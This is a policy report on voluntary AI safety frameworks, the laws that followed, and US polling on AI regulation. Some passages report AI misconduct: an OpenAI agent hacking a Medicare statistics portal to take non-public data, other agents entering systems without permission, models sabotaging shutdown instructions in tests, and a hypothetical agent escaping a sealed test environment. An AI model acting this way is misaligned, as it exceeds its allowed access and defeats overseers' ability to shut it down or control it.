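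The main argument for using voluntary commitments until Congress passes a law is that companies could start testing for biological and cyber risks immediately, while a statute might take years. The companies also agreed to test for wider effects on society, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and study discrimination and privacy, which made the commitments broader than most of the safety frameworks that followed.

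But the Associated Press noted in PBS News' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The companies intended the July commitments to last until regulations covered much the same ground. Without such regulations, they would continue indefinitely with nobody to enforce them.

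"We recognised in 2023 that voluntary pledges alone would not be enough," said Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped write the 2023 pledge, in a report by Sanger (2026). He said this was why President Biden followed up with an executive order. Buchanan was speaking in hindsight, but the White House's statements from 2023 support his account.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. It required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results, and it led to a US AI Safety Institute to set standards and test models before release. An executive order is the quickest way for an American president to follow up a voluntary promise, but the next president can quickly revoke it, as President Trump did in January 2025.

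Britain first asked companies for access to their models, and at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test them before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico story cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

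At Seoul the next month, the British and South Korean governments asked companies to publish safety frameworks. Outsiders can check this kind of promise much more easily, because anyone can see whether a company has published a document, whereas the public learned about the missing access only because a journalist found out. But publishing a framework is also easier for a company than letting government testers examine an unreleased model.

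Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and whether voluntary ones were enough given the trouble over access. The ministry answered neither question, replying that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

At the Seoul summit, 27 countries also agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's abilities would pose severe risks without safeguards, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Companies would then no longer have made the most important choice in their frameworks, where to set these thresholds, but the laws that followed mostly left that choice to them.

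### A template for law

In Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024* (2024), Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said the Seoul commitments set "a precedent for global standards on AI safety". This is close to the route from company practice to law that Hubinger described in 2023.

California followed this route openly. In the opening findings of Senate Bill 53, legislators wrote that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The law therefore requires large frontier developers to explain how they set thresholds, choose safeguards, protect unreleased model weights and assign responsibility inside the company. The policies METR compared already covered most of this.

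The main additions are duties to tell the government when something goes wrong and penalties for companies that do not comply.

| Law | Taken from company frameworks | Added by legislators | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | A published framework with thresholds, safeguards and internal responsibilities | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, a ban on misleading statements about compliance, and fines of up to $1 million per violation | Since 1 January 2026 |
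| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety plans | Incident reports within 72 hours, a state oversight office, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Main duties from 1 January 2027 |
| European Union, AI Act rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Risk assessment and safeguards, which companies can organise through a safety framework | Reports of serious incidents, and fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

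Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* gives the law's starting date, and WXXI News reported that developers had to register from November 2026. In Europe, signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025 but is still subject to the AI Act.

A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks can reward cautious drafting unless legislators also set minimum standards. Suppose one developer promises to test its models every three months and misses a test, while another promises to test "as appropriate" and does so once a year. Under California's law, the first developer may have broken its framework and could face a fine, while the second has probably done nothing wrong, even though it tests less often.

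California's law also lets companies change their frameworks, provided they publish and explain the changes within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, and it did not require the company to keep that commitment. But a company can no longer quietly break a promise in its legally required framework, because it has to follow the framework or publish a new one.

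For a company with annual revenue of $65 billion, California's maximum fine for one violation is about eight minutes' revenue, while the European maximum is about eleven days'. A company would probably worry more about a lawsuit from California's attorney general than about the fine, particularly if it was about to go public.

California requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require an outside audit, so developers decide how much outside assessment to have. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would go further. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), companies training frontier models would have to publish information about those models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review.

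The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power resembles a pause commitment, except that an official would decide when to use it and could seek civil or criminal penalties if the company refused to stop.

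In exchange, the wider package from which the bill came would override state laws on how developers build models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. According to Trahan's office, federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois (Senate Bill 315). States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Obernolte and Trahan had split their package into eleven bills, so any gain in safety would depend on Congress passing the federal duties along with the override.

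### A substitute for law

The Trump administration argues against binding rules primarily because it thinks they harm innovation. When the administration reorganised the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that governments had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* quotes him as saying, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with instructions to make voluntary agreements with developers.

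The administration's other main argument, according to Sanger, is that regulation would invite China to overtake the United States. In September 2026, Trump also called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. At the signing of the White House Accord later that month, he said the companies were "really going to be policing each other".

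Companies are in some ways well placed to police one another, because they understand each other's technology and would like to catch a rival skipping safety precautions. But Google cannot fine OpenAI or order it to stop a training run, and if all the companies skip the same precaution, none has much reason to complain.

Some Republicans in Congress argue, more practically, that legislators will write bad rules if they act before they understand the technology. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul asked whether a rule requiring a "kill switch", a way to shut down an advanced model, would force doctors to build one into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the danger instead.

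Paul's example is a good objection to a loosely written bill but a weaker one to binding rules in general, because legislators can limit a rule to the most capable models, as California did. Senator John Kennedy, the Republican whose bill Paul opposed, replied that another study could delay action further.

The best evidence for relying on voluntary restraint is that companies have sometimes shown it. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra although no law required it to. But it did so while federal regulators were investigating it and members of Congress were proposing new laws. Companies may show restraint partly because they fear what officials will do otherwise. If so, that restraint might not last once officials promised to leave them alone.

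Sanger notes that the government does not let drug companies approve their own drugs or Boeing certify its own planes. The aviation comparison is imperfect, because American regulators have long delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Congressional investigators partly blamed that arrangement for the crashes of two 737 Max aircraft in 2018 and 2019. Even so, the regulator could ground the planes, and no American agency has a similar general power over AI models.

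The administration has also tried to remove state rules. In 2025 it backed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which Republicans had put into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take it out. That December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome could also lose some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so states can keep enforcing theirs unless a court or Congress stops them.

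If the administration succeeded without passing a federal law, companies' promises would matter much more. The remaining legal checks would mostly be general laws, such as consumer protection law, that weren't written for frontier AI.

### The American testing centre

Officials who rely on companies' promises need a way to check whether the companies' safeguards work. In the United States, that is mainly the job of CAISI, which the administration later renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models before release, and until the summer of 2026 it also published results that outsiders could compare with the companies' claims.

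In June 2026 White House officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre continued its work internally. The order gave national security officials more influence over testing. OpenAI argued for preserving the centre's powers, while advisers including Sacks warned that overzealous testing, whoever ran it, could slow the release of new models.

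The centre had already lost a director that spring. In April, days after a former Anthropic researcher took charge, the White House asked him to resign. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute took over as acting director.

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a story from The Information relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official explained that there had been problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported that the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. La Nación reproduced the story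 as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings that would embarrass the industry. Others think the move might bring the centre more attention and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Nobody has shown that the White House altered a test result, but an outsider would struggle to tell because the centre no longer publishes its assessments.

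The administration's reliance on voluntary promises would be easier to defend if an independent tester published its findings. The public could then see which companies' safeguards failed, and customers and investors could respond without a new law. Some results are too dangerous to publish in full, such as instructions for getting past a model's defences against weapons questions, but the tester could leave out those details and still publish the rest.

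### Australia and the Medicare portal

A government that depends on companies to report their own failures may know little about them, as Australia found out. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

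Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tips from the public. Nobody opened the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

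A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I want to begin with an apology." He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, and accepted that this was a mistake. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent an email about it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

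Kwon also described the problem with leaving such decisions to a company. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said OpenAI had been trying to find "a standard to apply to our voluntary actions" and should have consulted more people about it. He said the company would support mandatory disclosure because it would set clear expectations. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

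The Australian government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and began considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents. Information Age expects the breach to strengthen the case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

A reporting law would have fixed only part of what went wrong. A limit of 15 days from discovery, like California's, would have required OpenAI to write to Australia about two weeks sooner, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. To shorten that delay, a government would have to require companies to monitor their agents. It would also need an office that reads reports when they arrive, since the email in this case went unopened.

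Australia would also have to choose carefully which incidents companies must report. California's definition of a critical safety incident focuses on deaths, injuries and signs of increased catastrophic risk. If Australia copied that definition, its law might not cover the breach that prompted it, in which an AI agent took non-public statistics from a government website.

### The Federal Trade Commission investigation

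American officials have used consumer protection law while waiting for a law on frontier AI. The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Keith (2026) notes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices but had not said whether it had found any violation.

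Two weeks later the FTC issued subpoenas to both companies, as it confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each set of demands runs to 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said people at other AI companies, which it did not name, had received similar demands.

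This kind of investigation could give a voluntary promise some legal force. If a company advertised that it would not release a model without certain safeguards, and then released one without them, the FTC could argue under existing law that the company had deceived its customers. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same week as the FTC's subpoenas, claiming it had violated consumer protection law.

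Consumer law works best against specific promises. It would be hard to build a deception case on Anthropic's current safety goals, for example, because the company has said they are not binding. Consumer law is also a poor fit for victims that had bought nothing from the company involved, such as Services Australia and the other organisations whose systems OpenAI's agents entered without permission.

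Politics may also affect the investigation. The FTC's chairman, Ferguson, belongs to the White House's AI task force, which Engadget considers more concerned with American leadership than with regulation. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. A published rule would make it easier to tell whether a regulator with broad discretion is pursuing a company for good reasons.

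### What Congress tried and what comes next

After the attack on Hugging Face, members of Congress proposed many bills but passed none on frontier safety before the November elections. Kennedy tried to speed his kill switch bill through the Senate on 16 September, but Paul objected. On 29 September Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (cited in Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

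Both senators had asked for unanimous consent, which lets a bill pass without a vote unless someone objects. A single objection is therefore little evidence of how many senators would have supported either bill. WLRN also lists Cruz among the backers of another AI safety bill that they had yet to introduce, so he did not oppose every safety law.

Senators had also been negotiating a broader law. They wanted it to give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Trump and the companies signed their voluntary Accord the same day.

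Progress in the House was slow too. Its science committee had approved most of the Obernolte package in July, but the FRONTIER Act was still in a different committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who supports the effort, said in September that he had yet to see "a serious AI bill come to the floor".

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control on 3 January 2027. They will then be able to issue subpoenas, which matters because major companies have ignored or failed to satisfy congressional requests for documents over the past two years, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US senator probes tech ballroom donors and FCC chief over records*. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who is due to lead the Senate's investigations subcommittee, has already threatened to subpoena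 technology companies that donated to Trump's White House ballroom.

Congress can investigate companies without regulating them, and Democrats' early plans for investigations were mostly about subjects other than voluntary frameworks. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers say they will investigate. Its entries from late November are mainly about whether Nvidia's chips reached China illegally, Google's treatment of schools, and technology companies' work for the Department of Homeland Security.

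Some Democrats want much stricter AI laws than any now in force. In September, Representative Greg Casar, who led the complaint about Google, and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a plan to permanently ban companies from developing superintelligence. Trump could veto such a law, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

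## What the public thinks of company self-regulation

Pollsters have often asked Americans who should make safety rules for AI. When people have to choose between the government and the companies, most choose the government. The size of that majority depends on the options a pollster offers, and many of the same people doubt that the government would do the job well.

### When people have to choose

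The most direct results are in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute, which researches and polls on AI policy, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. It found that 62 per cent preferred government-led safety standards, while 24 per cent preferred company-led ones. Asked about review of the most capable models, 65 per cent said it should be required and 22 per cent said it should be voluntary.

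The question about standards is closer to the dispute over voluntary frameworks. Government staff may still examine a model in a voluntary review, as the American testing centre does under its agreements with developers, whereas under a framework the company examines its own model and judges the result.

Only 8 per cent of voters chose no regulation over mandatory safety standards, with no regulation described by the institute as leaving responsibility for illegal activity with users. Three times as many chose company-led standards over the government's, so some voters seem to think companies regulating themselves is better than nobody regulating them.

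In a May poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, 71 per cent of respondents chose mandatory testing of AI models, 17 per cent chose voluntary testing by companies, and 12 per cent chose releasing models without testing. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) presents the poll as a finding about Republican voters, who usually support regulation less than other Americans do.

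*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports the results of a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. Respondents could pick more than one answer, and 54 per cent wanted the government to make rules for AI developers, while 53 per cent wanted companies to agree on a shared set. Only 16 per cent would let each company make its own rules, which is how voluntary frameworks work. The common limits that Amodei and Pachocki called for in 2026 are closer to shared rules, so the public may like the companies' newer proposals much better than their existing frameworks.

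*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll from December 2025 that asked registered voters who should oversee AI. State governments, Congress and the president together got 61 per cent, almost the same share that chose government-led standards six months later. The tech industry got 28 per cent, more than any other single option, but the poll had split government into three options.

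In a June 2026 poll, Verasight asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. Forty-nine per cent of respondents chose the government and 16 per cent chose the companies, while a third were unsure (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026).

| Poll | Sample | Choice | Result (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Required or voluntary review of the most capable models | Required 65, voluntary 22, unsure 13 |
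| Same poll | Same sample | Government-led or company-led standards | Government 62, companies 24, unsure 14 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, May 2026 | Republican voters, as The Hill presents it | Mandatory, voluntary or no testing | Mandatory 71, voluntary 17, none 12 |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Final say in safety disputes | Government 49, companies 16, unsure 35 |
| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Who should oversee AI | Tech industry 28, states 26, Congress 24, president 11, no regulation about 10 |
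| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | Who should make the rules (several answers allowed) | Government 54, companies jointly 53, each company 16 |

These polls vary in quality. Fox News drew its sample at random from a national voter file. The AI Policy Institute used online panels that people sign up for, then weighted the answers to match the electorate. Its 4.2-point margin of error does not account for differences between these volunteers and other voters that the weighting misses. Such an error is unlikely to reverse a lead of about 40 points, but it could easily produce a five-point gap between two groups. The institute also wrote its own questions, though YouGov got similar answers when it repeated some of the institute's earlier questions in 2023.

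### How the options change the answer

The AI Policy Institute asked two questions about a ban on local data centres, wording the ban identically in each. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57 per cent chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38 per cent when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety rules. That second alternative also included help for workers, so the safety rules may not account for the whole drop.

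The difference was even larger for a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's. Voters preferred a ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but preferred mandatory standards to a ban by 66 to 21. In 2023, when safety researchers were arguing over a pause, one of Karnofsky's readers told him that surveys showed considerable support for a strict one. Both sides could now quote this poll correctly, with campaigners for a ban citing the 63 per cent and opponents the 21.

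The figures on self-regulation also depend on the alternative offered. None of these pollsters asked people to choose between a voluntary framework with permanent outside evaluators, as Amodei has proposed, and review by a government agency that keeps losing its directors. Opinion might be much more evenly split on that choice. The pollsters also did not ask people who want a law what they would prefer if Congress failed to pass one. Most would probably prefer a voluntary framework to nothing, but the published results do not show this.

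Stronger wording can also reduce support for rules. In Gallup's poll, 80 per cent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent wanted speed even if it meant fewer rules. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found a smaller majority in August 2026, when 59 per cent agreed that AI should be "strictly regulated" because of its risks and 25 per cent preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation.

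Public opinion also depends on what the rules are supposed to protect. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, 80 per cent said AI regulation should give priority to the public interest and 19 per cent said innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Ipsos and Google instead asked Americans to choose between advances in science and medicine and regulation to protect industries that AI may affect. Respondents leaned towards innovation, by 53 per cent to 44, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Someone could easily give both answers, since protecting the public is different from protecting an industry.

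Even a politician's name can change a poll result. Verasight described a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, and told a random selection of respondents that it came from Senator Bernie Sanders. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that naming him lowered support from 69 to 64 per cent overall, and from 59 to 48 per cent among Republicans. Linking required review to a particular president or company might well shift opinion in the same way.

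Advocates sometimes claim more than a poll result can support. Gallup found that 97 per cent of Americans think AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from a group that campaigns for regulation, opens its case for a "crackdown" on technology companies with that figure. But Gallup then asked who should make the rules, and the answers included the companies themselves, so the 97 per cent could include people who want every company to write its own safety policy.

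### Why people want rules from a government they distrust

In February 2026, 59 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate it effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Since the two figures add up to 126 per cent, at least 26 per cent of Americans lacked confidence in both.

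People trusted companies less than the government in an October survey of 2,980 adults by the University of Southern California. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that 71 per cent had no trust at all in big tech companies to act in society's best interest over data centres, while 59 per cent had none in the national government. The survey covered a narrower subject than Pew's, and the difference in wording probably matters too, because "US companies" includes any firm that uses AI, whereas "big tech" makes people think of a few very rich ones.

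These answers can be consistent. Someone who thinks Congress is too timid to stand up to AI companies could reasonably tell Pew that she doubts it will regulate them effectively and tell the AI Policy Institute that she wants required review. In the October survey, 76 per cent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a science teacher in Utah made the same complaint about President Trump's approach, summing it up as "we're just going to allow these companies to do whatever they want".

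Distrust of the government also depends on who runs it. Pew found that between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from Biden to Trump, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government on AI rose from 54 to 74 per cent, while the share of Republicans fell from 70 to 61 per cent. Yet in June 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans told Verasight that the government should have the final say in safety disputes. Many Democrats seem to want the government to have that authority even though they distrust the people who would use it.

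Many people would rather have outsiders check AI systems. In Gallup's poll, 72 per cent wanted independent experts to test the systems before release, while 48 per cent wanted the government to do it and 37 per cent wanted each company to do it. In October 2026 Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts came first with 48 per cent and a new federal agency came second with 33 per cent, according to its report *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AI companies got 21 per cent, and 17 per cent of people trusted none of the bodies listed.

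A law that made companies submit to independent testing would suit these preferences fairly well, because the government would require the testing without having to judge the models itself. In late September, 86 per cent of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent were opposed, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Somebody would still have to choose and pay the experts who do the testing, and the answers might change if people learned that the companies would choose and pay them.

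The public does expect the companies to do much of the regulating. In Fox News's May poll, 54 per cent said the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI and 51 per cent said the same of the federal government, a difference too small to mean much. People can also want a company to be responsible for safety and still want someone else to check the result.

Few people trust AI companies enough to rely on self-regulation alone. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3 per cent had a lot. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, found that 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Most also wanted federal officials to have a major role in setting safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not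 doing enough*.

Verasight also asked about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. Of those polled, 43 per cent thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9 per cent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Many people therefore share the accelerationists' suspicion of regulatory capture, but they don't conclude, as many accelerationists do, that the government should regulate less.

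### How many people have no opinion

In June, while Anthropic and the Trump administration were disputing the safety of a new model, Verasight asked people, "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" Thirty per cent chose the government and 14 per cent chose Anthropic. The other 56 per cent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

Verasight reported that Americans trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic. That is accurate for respondents who chose one or the other, who split about 68 to 32. But of all 1,690 respondents, fewer than a third chose the government and about 14 per cent chose Anthropic. Party loyalty also affected the answers, since Republicans preferred the government by 38 per cent to 9. The result is weak evidence about whether the public would trust another company, or Anthropic under a different president.

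The same respondents appeared much more certain when Verasight asked whether companies should have to publish their safety test results, with 89 per cent in support and 11 per cent opposed. But the published answers to this question have no category for people who were unsure. On the questions where Verasight reports one, it included at least a third of respondents. The 89 per cent probably includes many people who like the sound of disclosure but had not thought about it before.

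Many people were also unsure in a 2025 survey of all 50 states by the Civic Health and Institutions Project, an academic polling group. The survey asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. Nationally, 41 per cent said not far enough, 27 per cent said too far, and about a third were unsure, according to Stanford's AI Index.

Still, people worry about a lack of AI regulation even when pollsters don't suggest it. Slingshot Strategies, a consulting firm, recorded 1,087 adults answering open questions about AI aloud in March and April 2026. In its *Focus Poll* (2026), lack of regulation was among the worries they raised most often, along with lost jobs and misinformation.

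### Parties, ages and countries

The AI Policy Institute calls the differences between the parties "negligible". For example, 67 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans supported government-led standards. Other polls found wider gaps. In the University of Southern California survey, 86 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. A September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

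One likely reason is that the institute asked about rules in general, whereas people who are asked whether the government is doing too little have to judge the Trump administration. Republicans who want stricter rules may not want to criticise their own president. Even so, most Republicans in each of these polls wanted more oversight or slower development.

Opinions about self-regulation differ more clearly by age. The AI Policy Institute found that 50 per cent of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred mandatory review to voluntary review, 15 points below the figure for all voters. In Fox News's December poll, younger voters were also more inclined than older ones to let the tech industry monitor its own products.

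It isn't clear that young people are less worried, though. The institute found that 41 per cent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over. The AP-NORC poll found more concern about the speed of AI among people under 30 than among those over 60. That poll used a panel recruited at random and asked a different question, and either difference could explain why the results conflict.

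Trust in government to regulate AI varies much more between countries than between American parties. In spring 2025 Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. On average 54 per cent did, according to Stanford's AI Index. The United States had the lowest share at 31 per cent, just behind Japan and Hungary. The share was 39 per cent in Britain and 81 per cent in Singapore.

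The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. In a Pew survey the same spring, 44 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, 13 points more than in the Ipsos poll. Neither survey asked people to choose between their government and AI companies. Singapore's high score therefore does not show that its people want stricter laws, since they may trust their government to decide when a law is unnecessary.

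Pew also found that, across 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Most leading developers are American, so people elsewhere depend heavily on promises by American companies and on a government that many of them do not trust to regulate AI.

### Whether preferences become votes

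The incidents of summer 2026 seem to have made AI a more important issue to people without greatly changing their opinion of it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who wanted more regulation rose from 60 per cent in December 2025 to 66 per cent in October 2026. Over the same period, the share who put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on rose from 7 per cent to 21 per cent.

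That put AI level with crime and taxes, but far behind inflation and the cost of living, which 61 per cent chose. A voter can want required safety reviews and still choose a candidate who opposes them because she cares more about the price of food. She may also see little difference between the candidates on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats to handle AI better, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans, and 39 per cent said neither party could do a good job. The Democrats' victory in November is therefore poor evidence that voters were rejecting company self-regulation.

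Most people say they would accept slower development in return for safety, but they also want the United States to stay ahead. In Gallup's poll, 79 per cent thought it important for the country to have more advanced AI than other countries. A politician who argued that a safety law would help China could appeal to many of the people who told Gallup they wanted rules. Their support for a law might fall once its opponents campaigned against it.

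Public support also does not make a policy technically feasible. The AI Policy Institute found that 86 per cent of voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, but it did not tell them how one would work. The institute notes that researchers still treat reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem, and that models have sabotaged shutdown instructions in tests. If Congress required an off switch, engineers would still have to work out how to build one that a capable model could not disable.

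## How each camp judged the White House Accord of September 2026

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want independent experts to test AI systems, and that they want the government to require it. On 29 September 2026, five weeks before the congressional elections, President Trump and the leaders of six companies promised independent experts without the requirement. They did so in a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" here simply means AI. Trump prefers the term, and the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it.)

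Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Common Dreams (2026) reports that Amazon's founder and representatives of Microsoft attended the meeting too. Neither company signed, though both have safety frameworks.

The accord's text is 308 words long and fits on one page, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post critical of it. People who usually argue about different documents, or different versions of the same one, all judged the same text this time.

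### What the companies agreed to

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord, which makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely and sets out four "layers of controls and audits".

The first layer is internal controls. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release, especially for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It should also make sure its models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had done that year. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and an independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved.

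Suppose a company tests an agent's hacking skills in a sealed environment and the agent finds a way onto the internet. The company's monitoring should detect and stop it. The internal team should already have tested that monitoring, perhaps by staging an escape. The auditor would repeat the test rather than rely on the team's result, and the board committee would read both reports and make sure the company closed the gap.

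Banks and other regulated businesses already work this way. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains the principle that managers should not be the only judges of whether their own controls work. The auditor is the most important addition for AI companies, because even California's law does not require an outside audit.

It was also a change for the White House. In *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, Eastland (2026) writes that Trump's officials had distrusted many of the groups best able to do such reviews because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slowing AI down.

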